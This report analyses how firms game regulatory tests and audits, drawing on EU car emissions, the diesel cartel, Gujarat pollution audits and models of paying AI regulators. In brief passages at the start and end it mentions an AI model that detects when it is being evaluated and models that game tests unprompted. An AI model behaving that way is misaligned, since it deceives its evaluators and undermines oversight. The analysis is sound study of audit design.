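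Truong and colleagues prove that if an evaluator doesn't know every task that matters to society, no fixed, published set of test tasks can guarantee the best model. They propose drawing a task at random from a private set after the developer has chosen its model. The developer then does best by preparing for everything it thinks might come up. If it overestimates what the evaluator knows, it may prepare for tasks the evaluator has never thought of. The method works well only if the developer's guesses roughly match what matters to society.

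A score based on a single task is very noisy, and each round of testing shows the developer more of what the evaluator tests. Suppose there are *N* relevant tasks and the evaluator reveals *k* of them in each of *t* rounds. If the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters, the upper limit on the harm from narrow training grows in proportion to

*kt* / (*kt* + *N*).

With 400 relevant tasks and 8 revealed per round, this fraction reaches one half after 50 rounds. If only 2 are revealed per round, it reaches one fifth in the same time, but the scores have about four times the variance.

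The evaluator can limit the damage from narrow training by finding and filling gaps in its tests. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data on how 48 AI systems answered the 13,542 questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. They reduced the questions to eight underlying skills and gave the evaluator tasks covering only four of them. When the evaluator never corrected its tests, the loss from narrow training kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. When the evaluator did correct its tests, the loss peaked and then fell. The loss was worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated its tests, which they say many benchmarks do by default.

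Writing new tests may be the hard part. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public evaluation suite for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check, so the public has to trust the evaluator more.

Secrecy helps only against gaming that depends on knowing the content of the test. A secret speed schedule would have made Volkswagen's fraud harder, but the car's software could still have detected the test because the wheels were turning while the steering wheel stayed still. An AI model that can detect when it is being evaluated raises the same problem.

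Randomness can also put off applicants who deserve to pass. Qiu and Shan give the example of a bank that buys liquid assets before a liquidity test and sells them before a leverage test. Testing both at once prevents this, and randomising the order makes it riskier. Yet Qiu and Shan find that when applicants can only fake, strict pass marks and a fixed, known order work best. The pass marks needed to keep out everyone unqualified also exclude some qualified applicants. A fixed, known order is easier for applicants, so more of the qualified ones pass.

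### When firms learn where the limit is

Publishing a precise rule also helps honest firms comply, so secrecy has a drawback. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated how firms might respond when a regulator makes a rule precise enough for a computer to apply. Each simulated market had 80 firms, which chose among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule required to openly breaking it. They learned by trial and error over 240 periods and copied profitable competitors. The simulation tracked how many firms ended up just inside the limit, both in their true conduct and in the signal the regulator measured.

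| Rule | Share just inside the limit, true conduct | Share just inside the limit, measured signal | Harm to consumers (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, never changed | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 |
| Precise, never changed | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 |
| Precise, updated in response to harm and clustering | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 |
| Precise, with anti-gaming design | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 |

With the precise rule, more firms moved close to the limit and harm rose. The measured signal exaggerated this movement because better measurement also revealed firms that were already near the limit. Updating the rule reduced harm slightly but had no clear effect on how many firms stayed close to the limit.

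The anti-gaming design randomised some of the audits and added an outcome check that triggered a review when signs of actual harm appeared. In matched runs, it lowered the share of firms just inside the limit by 0.032 and harm by 0.025, compared with the unchanging precise rule. The outcome check accounted for most of the reduction in harm. In a smaller set of runs, harm was 0.177 with the full design, 0.179 without the randomised audits and 0.197 without the outcome check.

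The design only brought harm back to about its level under the vague rule. Audits did not increase, but the regulator intervened more than twice as often with the outcome check in place. About 80 per cent of firms still used strategies classed in the simulation as exploiting the edge of the rule, down from 87 per cent. The reduction in clustering also disappeared under a wider definition of "just inside the limit".

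These figures all come from simulated firms. For each strategy, He chose the costs and harms, and made moving towards the limit both cheaper for the firm and more harmful to consumers. The precise rule also made it easier for firms to adjust and to copy one another. When only the accuracy of the signal improved, the share of firms truly near the limit was 0.376, compared with 0.413 when everything changed together. Much of the clustering therefore depends on the other assumptions. The low *p*-values show that the results hold across random runs of the same simulation, not that they hold for real firms. As a next step, He suggests checking whether real firms cluster near legal limits after regulators put their rules into machine-readable form.

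## What happened when real standards were tightened?

Researchers need a measure of true safety that manufacturers can't influence, taken before and after a rule change, to find out whether a stricter standard backfires in a real market. Few industries have one, but the European car market does, because roadside sensors and fuel records show how cars perform when their owners drive them.

### Nitrogen oxides on European roads

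Between 2000 and 2014 the EU repeatedly lowered its limit on nitrogen oxides from new cars but still tested them only in the laboratory. In *The Effect of Tightening Standards on Automakers' Non‐compliance*, Hu, Chopra and Chen (2021) studied on-road emissions from 148,837 vehicles from 42 makers, measured over those 15 years. They used regression discontinuity, which here means comparing cars built just before and just after a stricter limit arrived. Those cars should be much alike in other ways, so if the share exceeding the limit jumps at that point, the new limit is probably the cause.

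They concluded that without effective monitoring, tightening the limit directly increased non-compliance. Non-compliance was higher among makers with less advanced emission controls, which the base model predicts because those makers have a higher θ. It was also higher among makers whose customers could easily switch to a competitor's car.

The base model leaves out competition, which affects whether makers comply. Luce (2021), in *Tightening Vehicle Emissions Standards Resulted in Higher Rates of Automaker Non-Compliance*, explains that car buyers care about price and safety and can hardly judge emissions. A maker that fits an expensive catalytic converter can't easily charge more for the car if a competitor sells a similar one without it. The maker can accept a lower profit, make the car lighter or less powerful, leave the market or cheat.

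This study is the most direct test of the question because the strictness of the standard actually varied. But more non-compliance doesn't necessarily mean less safety. If a car emits 0.20 grams per kilometre on the road and the limit falls from 0.25 to 0.18, the car now breaks the limit but pollutes no more than before. The rule would backfire only if makers responded by building dirtier cars. Luce reports only that tightening failed to curb emissions on the road, which would make the stricter limits ineffective rather than harmful.

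A high reading from a roadside sensor also doesn't prove that a maker cheated, since the car may have been accelerating uphill. But hills and driving habits don't change on the day a new limit takes effect, so they can't easily explain a jump in non-compliance at that point.

The same laboratory system worked better for other pollutants. According to Nick Molden, the founder of the vehicle-testing company Emissions Analytics, three-way catalysts quickly dealt with the main pollutants from petrol cars, and filters dealt with diesel smoke. Nitrogen oxides from diesels were harder to control, as Volkswagen's engineers found. A weak test may do little damage when manufacturers can comply honestly at low cost.

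### How large was the effect?

Hu and Chopra had estimated the size of the effect in a 2016 working paper, but its figures are separate from those of the 2021 study because it used a different sample and method. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) describes the earlier work. Using sensor data on 288,350 vehicles recorded between 2000 and 2012, Hu and Chopra modeled how each vehicle's emissions related to the limit, its price, its other characteristics and the competition it faced.

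They found that tightening the limit by 1 per cent raised the probability of misconduct by 1.72 per cent. This was almost twice the combined effect of their two measures of competition, the maker's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers.

Whether an effect of that size satisfies the backfire condition depends on how many cars already break the limit. In the base model, average safety falls if tightening the limit by 1 per cent shrinks the compliant share by more than 1 per cent. If half of cars already break the limit, tightening by 1 per cent raises their share to 50.86 per cent. The compliant share then shrinks by 1.72 per cent, from 50 to 49.14 per cent, so average safety falls. If only a fifth break the limit, the compliant share shrinks by about 0.4 per cent and average safety rises. Average safety is unchanged when about 37 per cent of cars already break the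 limit.

This calculation overstates the danger, because real cars over the limit still have some emission controls. Hu and Chopra also found that makers met the limit on expensive cars, where the profit covered the cost, and on low-powered cars, whose buyers cared less about losing acceleration, so the same company could comply on one model and not another.

Hu and Chopra also estimated the effect of loosening the limit. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU doubled the amount of nitrogen oxides it would accept, according to Kellogg Insight. In their model, this change reduced misconduct by 9 to 11 per cent in the short term. The 1.72 figure evidently does not hold for large changes, since it would imply a fall of about 70 per cent.

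### Carbon ratings and Dutch fuel cards

The EU's carbon dioxide rule for cars shows more clearly what carmakers did to actual emissions. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' official fuel consumption with the fuel they used on the road. A car's carbon dioxide emissions depend directly on how much fuel it burns, so if its fuel rating is false, its carbon dioxide rating is too.

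Reynaert and Sallee's data came from a Dutch company that issues fuel cards, mostly to drivers of employer-provided cars. At each fill-up, the company recorded the litres bought and the driver entered the odometer reading. After removing unreliable entries, they had about 24 million fill-ups by 266,616 drivers. For each type of car, they calculated how much more fuel it used than its official rating implied.

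| Year the car was first released | Extra fuel used on the road |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 8% |
| 2002 | 11% |
| 2006 | 13% |
| 2008 | 18% |
| 2010 | 26% |
| 2012 | 37% |
| 2014 | 53% |

The EU announced its carbon rule for cars in 2007, passed it in 2009 and phased it in from 2012 to 2015. In an earlier draft of their paper, Reynaert and Sallee reported that official fuel consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for 2006 cars to under 4 for 2014 cars. Consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 litres for 2008 cars to 5.9 for 2014 cars. They calculated that about 65 per cent of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false.

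Makers could do this in many ways. The rules didn't expressly forbid modifying the test car, so they removed optional equipment and side mirrors, taped over bodywork seams and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to run efficiently at the speeds used in the test. The gap grew at every large maker and was widest at Renault, Toyota and Ford. It also grew across each maker's range, which makes sense because the rule applied to the average of all the cars a company sold.

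The penalty was graded and steep. A company whose cars averaged more than 130 grams per kilometre, adjusted for their weight, owed €5 per car for the first gram over, rising to €95 for each gram beyond 134. At the 2007 average of 146 grams, it would have owed €1,280 per car. Every company met the full target by 2014, a year early. In the earlier examples, a graded penalty restrained cheats because it grew with the true shortfall. This penalty was based on the measured shortfall, so a company could reduce its fine by taping over seams to lower the test result.

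Drivers, rather than makers, could have caused the growing gap, but it remains after Reynaert and Sallee adjust for the car model, distance driven and time of year. Accounting for the car's age lowers the estimated increase in the gap by 2014 from about 41 percentage points to 34. People with company cars may drive carelessly because someone else pays for the fuel, but this would affect the trend only if their habits changed.

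People might also drive less carefully when fuel costs them less per kilometre. In the draft, Reynaert and Sallee reject this explanation because it implies that the gap would grow faster for diesels, which use less fuel, and they say it did not. But the appendix to the published version shows that the gap had grown by about 49 points for diesels and 32 for petrol cars by 2014. Less careful driving may therefore explain a little of the increase, though hardly the 32 points for petrol cars.

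This study doesn't isolate the effect of strictness. The same laboratory test had supplied the figures on consumer labels for about a decade before the carbon rule. The EU then set a legal limit on the result, and several countries tied taxes to it at around the same time. The main change was how much money depended on the test. Every maker faced the new rule, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

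### Did the carbon rule backfire?

Tightening emission standards for cars reduced actual emissions, but by much less than the official figures suggested. Reynaert's *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (2020) found that official emission ratings fell by 14 per cent. Carmakers achieved this through a mixture of better technology and gaming, rather than by shifting sales towards cleaner models or making their cars smaller. Actual emissions fell by 5 per cent, against a target of 18 per cent, according to the Toulouse School of Economics' summary of his results, *Do vehicle emission standards work?* (2021).

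Unlike the firms in the base model, carmakers combined real improvement with gaming. They adopted new technology while it was cheap enough and met the rest of the target through gaming.

Reynaert estimates that the losses to buyers and makers outweighed the value of the carbon saved by the 5 per cent cut in emissions. When he adds the rule's effects on local pollution, congestion and accidents, the total becomes slightly positive. Better enforcement would have made makers buy more expensive technology and raised car prices, but he finds that the much larger cut in emissions would have made the policy worthwhile.

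The EU also allowed heavier cars to emit more, which made it harder for a company to comply by selling more of its light models. In Reynaert's simulations, a single target for all weights cuts actual emissions by 11 per cent, because companies adjust their prices to sell more low-emission cars. Germany, whose carmakers sell heavy cars, had lobbied for the weight adjustment, while France and Italy opposed it.

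### Why car buyers did not object

Reynaert and Sallee find that car buyers as a group gained from the gaming, even if it fooled them. One might have expected them to punish a maker whose cars use 50% more fuel than advertised.

Gaming leads some buyers to choose the wrong car, because they believe it will be cheaper to run than it is. It also changes prices. Without a carbon rule, a misleadingly good fuel rating makes the car seem better, so the maker charges more and buyers lose from both the wrong choice and the higher price. With a carbon rule, gaming saves the maker the cost of complying honestly, and competition leads it to pass part of that saving on to buyers.

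In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, the effect on prices was much larger than the loss from mistaken choices. *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law*, an early draft (Reynaert and Sallee, 2016), gives figures for a rule requiring 5 per cent better fuel economy. Gaming by all makers benefited buyers by about €200 per car under that rule, while the same amount of gaming with no rule cost them about €25.

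These sums leave out the harm from the extra carbon dioxide, which falls on everyone. The draft puts the difference between apparent and actual savings at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, assuming that a ton of carbon does $40 of damage. Buyers as a group would be better off if nobody gamed, but each one does better with a cheaper car. A regulator therefore can't count on customers to complain, and Reynaert and Sallee suggest that this is why makers gamed so much more after the rule was introduced.

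Competition adds to the problem. They find that when all other makers are honest, a carbon rule roughly triples the profit a single maker can gain by gaming.

### When companies cheat together

In the base model each company decides alone whether to cheat, but in July 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had agreed to limit how well their diesels cleaned their exhaust. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the case to study why competitors would break a rule together.

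The cars used the same kind of urea system as one of the Volkswagens tested in California. Bigger fluid tanks take up boot space, and drivers dislike refilling tanks between annual services. The three companies agreed to keep tanks small and have them refilled once a year, so the cars had to use less fluid per kilometre and polluted more. In the data that Alé-Chilet and colleagues assembled for 2007 to 2018, the average tank held 16 litres, about 13 litres less than it needed for compliance. On the road, diesels emitted three times the limit on average, and more than 70 per cent of them exceeded it.

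Complying would have required 13 more litres of tank capacity, which at an estimated €36 a litre would have cost the maker roughly €470 a car. Buyers would also have paid €230 to avoid the resulting loss of boot space.

It isn't obvious why a company would want its competitors to cheat as well. A competitor that fits a large tank has a more expensive car with a smaller boot, which is good for everyone else's sales. Alé-Chilet and colleagues show that an agreement to do less can pay only if it reduces the penalty each company expects. They suggest three ways it could do so:

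- A government may hesitate to punish a whole industry, and the damage to each company's reputation is smaller when several are caught.
- A competitor that is cheating too is unlikely to report anyone.
- A small tank looks less suspicious when other makers' tanks are also small.

The first applied strongly in Europe, where the EU set the limits but national governments enforced them, often on their own carmakers. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that acting together cut the three companies' expected penalties by at least €150 million to €571 million, depending on what they would have done otherwise.

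The base model is easy to extend to this case. Suppose every firm has a θ of 2 and the requirement is 5, so honesty costs 10. A firm that cheats alone expects to pay 12, so it stays honest. If the expected fine halves from 10 to 5 when everyone cheats, the total cost of cheating falls to 7 and every firm does better by cheating. The same rule with the same inspectors could then produce either full compliance or none. A regulator who saw full compliance might think the rule could be tightened, even though a secret agreement among the firms would be enough to end that compliance.

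Alé-Chilet and colleagues can't say for certain what would have happened without the agreement. In one of their scenarios, the whole industry would have complied. In another, the industry was already breaking the limit and the three companies only made matters worse. Increasingly strict limits had made the fluid system necessary for larger diesels, but the study provides evidence about enforcement and doesn't compare behaviour before and after a particular tightening.

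The published version, *Colluding Against Environmental Regulation* (2026), puts the net loss to society at €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion, about twice the estimate in the 2023 draft. The draft also states that the Commission's fine was €2.7 billion and that this was enough to cover the damage. But according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021), the EU fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, well below the low end of the published range.

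### Exam scores and bank loans

Teachers and banks have also gamed thresholds, though the best-known studies of them are more informative about measurement and stakes than about strictness. New York's high-school students have to pass state exams, the Regents, to graduate. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) found that teachers marking papers at their own schools raised many scores from just below a pass mark to just above it. The practice ended after the authorities changed how papers were marked. The study compares results before and after those changes, so it shows that better measurement can stop gaming, but not whether a higher pass mark would have caused more of it.

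The Regents case also differs from the car case in who gains. A teacher who adds two marks to a borderline paper may just want to help the student. These teachers make small changes near the pass mark, whereas a company that can falsify a result at the same cost, however large the falsification, may abandon safety altogether.

Banks have to fund part of their lending with their shareholders' money, and riskier loans require more of it. After 2007, German banks could estimate the risk with their own statistical models if the regulator approved them. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that banks using their own models systematically understated risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. The regulator had changed who measured the risk and how much the capital requirement depended on that measurement. The basic required ratio of capital to risk-weighted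 loans stayed the same, so again the study can't show the effect of a stricter threshold.

### Relax the limit or improve the test?

Hu and Chopra concluded that regulators with poor monitoring should loosen their limits until they can detect cheating. Chopra told Kellogg Insight, "There's no point in tightening the standards if you can't improve monitoring and enforcement." His claim holds in the base model when detection is weak and firms have similar costs.

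The carbon rule is a counterexample to the strong form of this claim. Monitoring was poor and makers gamed the test heavily, yet emissions still fell by 5 per cent. A looser limit might have reduced both the gaming and the real improvement. It would also have disappointed any company that had invested in honest compliance, and taught the others that they could get a rule changed by breaking it together.

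Hu and Chopra's case is stronger for nitrogen oxides, where successive limits seem to have achieved little on the road. Even there, they forecast that doubling the limit would reduce misconduct by only 9 to 11 per cent. A rise or fall in violations also doesn't necessarily mean a matching change in pollution, because the limit that defines a violation has changed too.

The EU's response to the Volkswagen scandal is hard to classify as either tightening or loosening. Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions* contrasts the United States, which tightened its testing procedures, with the EU, which gave carmakers more time to adjust. But the EU also added a road test, in which a car carries a portable analyser like the one that exposed Volkswagen. Cars were allowed to emit double the laboratory limit in the road test, while the laboratory limit itself did not change.

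A rule with a looser limit could therefore require more in practice. Diesels had been emitting about three times the limit on the road, with no legal consequence for most of them. A car at that level would have to cut its emissions by about a third to pass a road test set at twice the limit. The EU had accepted a looser limit in exchange for a test that came closer to measuring the emissions it cared about.

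Molden, who runs a business that tests cars on the road, says that on-road testing has helped reduce emissions. He has an interest in making this claim, but it is plausible. The laboratory limit didn't change, so a stricter limit can't explain the improvement. The scandal may explain some of it, since carmakers had just seen what Volkswagen had to pay and probably expected closer scrutiny regardless of which test was used.

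Luce reports two other solutions that Hu suggests. A regulator could let companies that miss the limit buy credits, as some electricity producers do, or it could require a particular technology instead of a result. Credits would give a company that is struggling to meet the limit a legal alternative to cheating, though someone would still have to measure how many it needs. A technology requirement would have done little about the German carmakers, because their cars had the right equipment. The problem was the size of the tank and how little fluid the system used.

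In a 2016 draft, Reynaert and Sallee propose taxing fuel to avoid the carbon dioxide test altogether. Drivers would pay for every litre they burned, so a maker that understated its cars' consumption would be cheating its own customers, who would have a reason to object. A fuel tax wouldn't work for nitrogen oxides, because two cars that burn the same amount of fuel can emit very different amounts of them.

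## Does changing who pays the auditor reduce false reports?

Carmakers ran most of their own certification tests. Many other rules require a company to hire an outside auditor, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports a violation may lose the client to one who wouldn't have reported it.

For an auditor who cares only about money, a false report pays when

cost of measuring avoided + business gained by pleasing the client > chance of discovery × loss on discovery.

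If nobody checks auditors' work, they face no penalty for false reports. They gain by pleasing the client, and they save the work of measuring anything. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, point out that financial accounts, food safety and carbon offsets all rely on auditors hired by the party they audit. They knew of no market where someone else hired the auditor, so they created one.

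### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the mid-1990s the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, had fewer than 150 technical officers for more than 10,000 plants, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Fighting Pollution with Data* (2016). In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor and submit a yearly audit. The court anticipated the conflict of interest, so auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

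These safeguards didn't work. Plants and auditors told Duflo and colleagues that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to the study's funder, adds that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

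Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and randomly moved half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
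- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year the colleges re-checked a sample of these plants too, which showed how false the auditors' reports were. For particulates (soot and dust) from boilers, the auditors reported 73 per cent of plants just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. They found 59 per cent of plants over the limit, compared with 7 per cent in the auditors' reports.

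The re-checks did not find the cluster of results just below the limit that auditors had reported. They would have found it if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply. Some plants that auditors reported as barely compliant were much cleaner, which suggests that auditors often wrote down a passing number without measuring.

Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. The re-checks found that 44 per cent of readings at plants under the old system were over the limit, so auditors there had reported only about a third of violations (a hit rate of about 0.35 in the base model). If plants under the new system broke the limit as often, their auditors reported nearly nine in ten (a hit rate of about 0.88).

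In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants under the new one. Any tendency for more honest auditors to volunteer for the new system therefore doesn't explain the result.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. For organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. These plants discharged 191 milligrams per litre on average, and the limit was 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the smaller fall in air pollution could be due to chance. Part of the estimated effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings, the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard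 deviations.

The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also be chance. The dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up, because the regulator was far more likely to punish extreme violations. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with under 10 per cent for plants less than 50 per cent over the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Pollution in Gujarat fell with little change in the compliance rate, whereas in the European car data violations could rise without cars getting dirtier.

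The same researchers also roughly doubled government inspections at a random half of plants, from two a year to four. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. They suggest that an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty. The difference between this fall and the 0.21 fall from better audits may be chance, so this is weak evidence that better audits work better than more inspections.

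The limits stayed the same during the experiment, but a stricter limit would probably have achieved little under the old system, because an auditor who invents a reading just below 150 can just as easily invent one just below 100.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on equipment, and brought benefits of $7,300 per plant. Around three in ten plants still filed no audit, as under the old system, and the dirtiest plants have the most to gain by not filing.

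### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment doesn't show whether changing who pays the auditor reduces false reports on its own, because every plant in the new system also got randomly assigned auditors, re-checks and a higher audit fee. The sample was too small to test these parts separately, and some would probably fail alone. Under random assignment, a reputation for leniency no longer wins an auditor work, but a plant can still offer its auditor a bribe. Re-checks make a false report riskier, but an auditor who needs to be rehired may take the risk. Without re-checks, an auditor can collect a higher fee and still file false reports.

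Auditors under the new system reported gradually less pollution during the first year, but their reported levels jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the accuracy pay began. This timing suggests that the accuracy pay may have contributed, but it is weaker evidence than the random comparison because anything else that changed for those plants at that moment could also have caused the jump.

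If Duflo and colleagues' cost estimates are right, the accuracy pay can't have been the only reason auditors reported honestly. Doing the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, while the difference between the highest and lowest pay rates was 17,500 rupees. An auditor who thought only of that year's fees would have invented the readings and accepted the lowest rate. Fear of losing future work, or the certificate, probably mattered too.

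The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if the colleges began colluding with the auditors they checked.

### When test stations compete for drivers

Random assignment took away the plants' freedom to choose an auditor. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied what happens when customers have more choice. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of the test. Garages therefore can't attract drivers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car fails is 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer can be worth more than $2,000 a year in servicing and repairs.

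Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional station within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so this is one extra pass for every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first nearby competitor had about three times that effect, and pass rates kept rising until there were five or six competitors.

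Those numbers are small compared with the total amount of fraud. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed, mostly on an older test that was easier to fake. The state also carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of stations in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

Bennett and colleagues didn't assign competitors at random, and garages may cluster where cars are in better condition. They adjusted for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, and also checked cases where competition shouldn't matter. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, were no more lenient when other stations were nearby. Ordinary stations with others nearby were also no more lenient towards luxury cars, whose owners seldom shop around.

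The test reads fault records from the car's own computer. A mechanic can erase these records, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which take some driving to complete. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two checks incomplete, while newer cars were allowed only one. Competition from nearby garages raised the pass rate for the older cars but had almost no effect on the newer ones, which is the best evidence that garages were cheating. The small change from two incomplete checks to one may therefore have removed most of the harm from competition without changing who paid for the test.

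### Paying private regulators of AI companies

In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set safety targets for AI companies, license private regulators to enforce them, and make every company hire one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government should pay these regulators when it can't tell good ones from bad.

In Bova and colleagues' main example, a good regulator spends 1 more than a poor one and catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while a poor one never does. AI companies can see how hard their regulator works before they decide whether to be careful. The government has 1.2 to spend per company. It can pay this as a bounty only when a regulator catches an unsafe company, or it can pay every regulator and take the money back from those that miss one. Bova and colleagues call the second scheme a "vigilant" incentive.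 The table shows what a regulator earns.

| What companies do | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, poor regulator | Vigilant, good regulator | Vigilant, poor regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Careful only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Never careful | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The outcome depends on the middle row. Under the bounty, a good regulator makes companies careful, so it catches nobody and loses the money it spent. Regulators then learn to do a poor job, and companies become careless again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a good regulator still never collects it. The vigilant scheme pays regulators for deterrence, so being a good regulator is worthwhile as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of 1.

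This problem was milder for the agency that audited only when it expected to find cheats, because some firms kept cheating. Here, companies see the regulator's effort before deciding whether to cheat, so a good regulator finds no cheats.

Under the vigilant scheme, a poor regulator earns more than a good one when companies are always careful, so regulators become lax and some companies become careless again.

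In this model, skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster that would lose it the race's prize. If skipping it makes development 1.5 times as fast, the companies as a group do better by being careful when the risk of disaster is above about a third. Without regulation, they are careful only when the risk is above about 78 per cent, because each is afraid of losing the race. Regulation helps when the risk is between those two levels. Below a third, slowing careless companies down does more harm than good, which Bova and colleagues call overregulation.

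Unsafe companies ignore a regulator that catches too few of them, but one that catches too many deters risks that the model counts as worth taking. A detection rate of about 0.6 works best when a company that gets caught has to work at half the speed of a careful one. Paying regulators more also increases overregulation, because good ones then stay in business even where they can't deter anyone. A government agency with the same detection rate would end carelessness wherever regulation helps, but it would overregulate far more because it has no reason to withdraw where it isn't needed.

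This case against strong detection relies on the basic model's assumption that a disaster harms only the company that causes it. A one-in-three chance of disaster is hard to accept if anyone else could be harmed. When Bova and colleagues add large enough public harms to the model, overregulation is no longer an important concern, and higher payments and detection rates become worthwhile.

The vigilant scheme also requires the government to find out which unsafe companies a regulator missed, so the government still needs its own inspectors. The model leaves out bribery, and nobody has tried the scheme on AI companies. The closest real-world evidence comes from Gujarat, where re-checks revealed what auditors had missed, and auditors earned accuracy pay for correct readings, whether good or bad for the plant.

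### What carries over to AI audits

An AI company that picks its own evaluator can drop one that reports bad results, just as a textile plant could, whether the audit is voluntary or required by law. This conflict of interest doesn't depend on what the auditor measures, so taking the choice and the payment away from the company should make AI audits more honest too. Doing only one of these may not be enough. New York garages were lenient in order to get repair work, even though the state fixed the test fee. An evaluator that also sells a company consulting or security work would have the same reason to please it. Better reports also need to have consequences. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator was known to cut off plants like them.

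Re-checking is harder to apply to AI evaluations. A college could return ten days after the auditor, sample the same chimney by the same standard method, and treat a large disagreement as the auditor's mistake. But an AI model's score on a test of dangerous abilities can depend on the instructions, tools and time the testers give it, so two honest teams may get different results. Paying evaluators to agree with a second team might only lead both teams to use the same method, even if it is weak.

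A Gujarat auditor who skipped the work had to make up a number, which a re-check could contradict. But an AI evaluator whose client wants a low capability score can run every test and report the results truthfully, without trying very hard to bring out what the model can do. A re-check would expose this only if the second team tried harder.

Random assignment also needs plenty of auditors. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms for its 473 plants, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models and few organisations can test them. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in financial accounting. For AI, an outside body could choose each developer's evaluator for several years and pay it from a common fund. But with so few developers, an evaluator that hopes to do any kind of work for one of them later still has a reason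 to be lenient with it now.

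## How can results against AI thresholds be manipulated, and what is known to have happened?

Misleading AI results can come from a lenient evaluator, but a developer can also keep a powerful model under a compute limit, test it with little effort, reinterpret a threshold or publish only its best score. A model can also game a test without anyone asking it to. Some of these routes have proven cases, based on open records or direct observation. Others are supported only by allegations or by an argument that they are possible. None of the cases below is a proven falsification of a regulated AI safety result. Most involve voluntary policies or commercial rankings, for which no law had set a pass mark.

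### Capability that the compute count misses

Regulators use training compute as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and because a developer knows the figure before anyone tests the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

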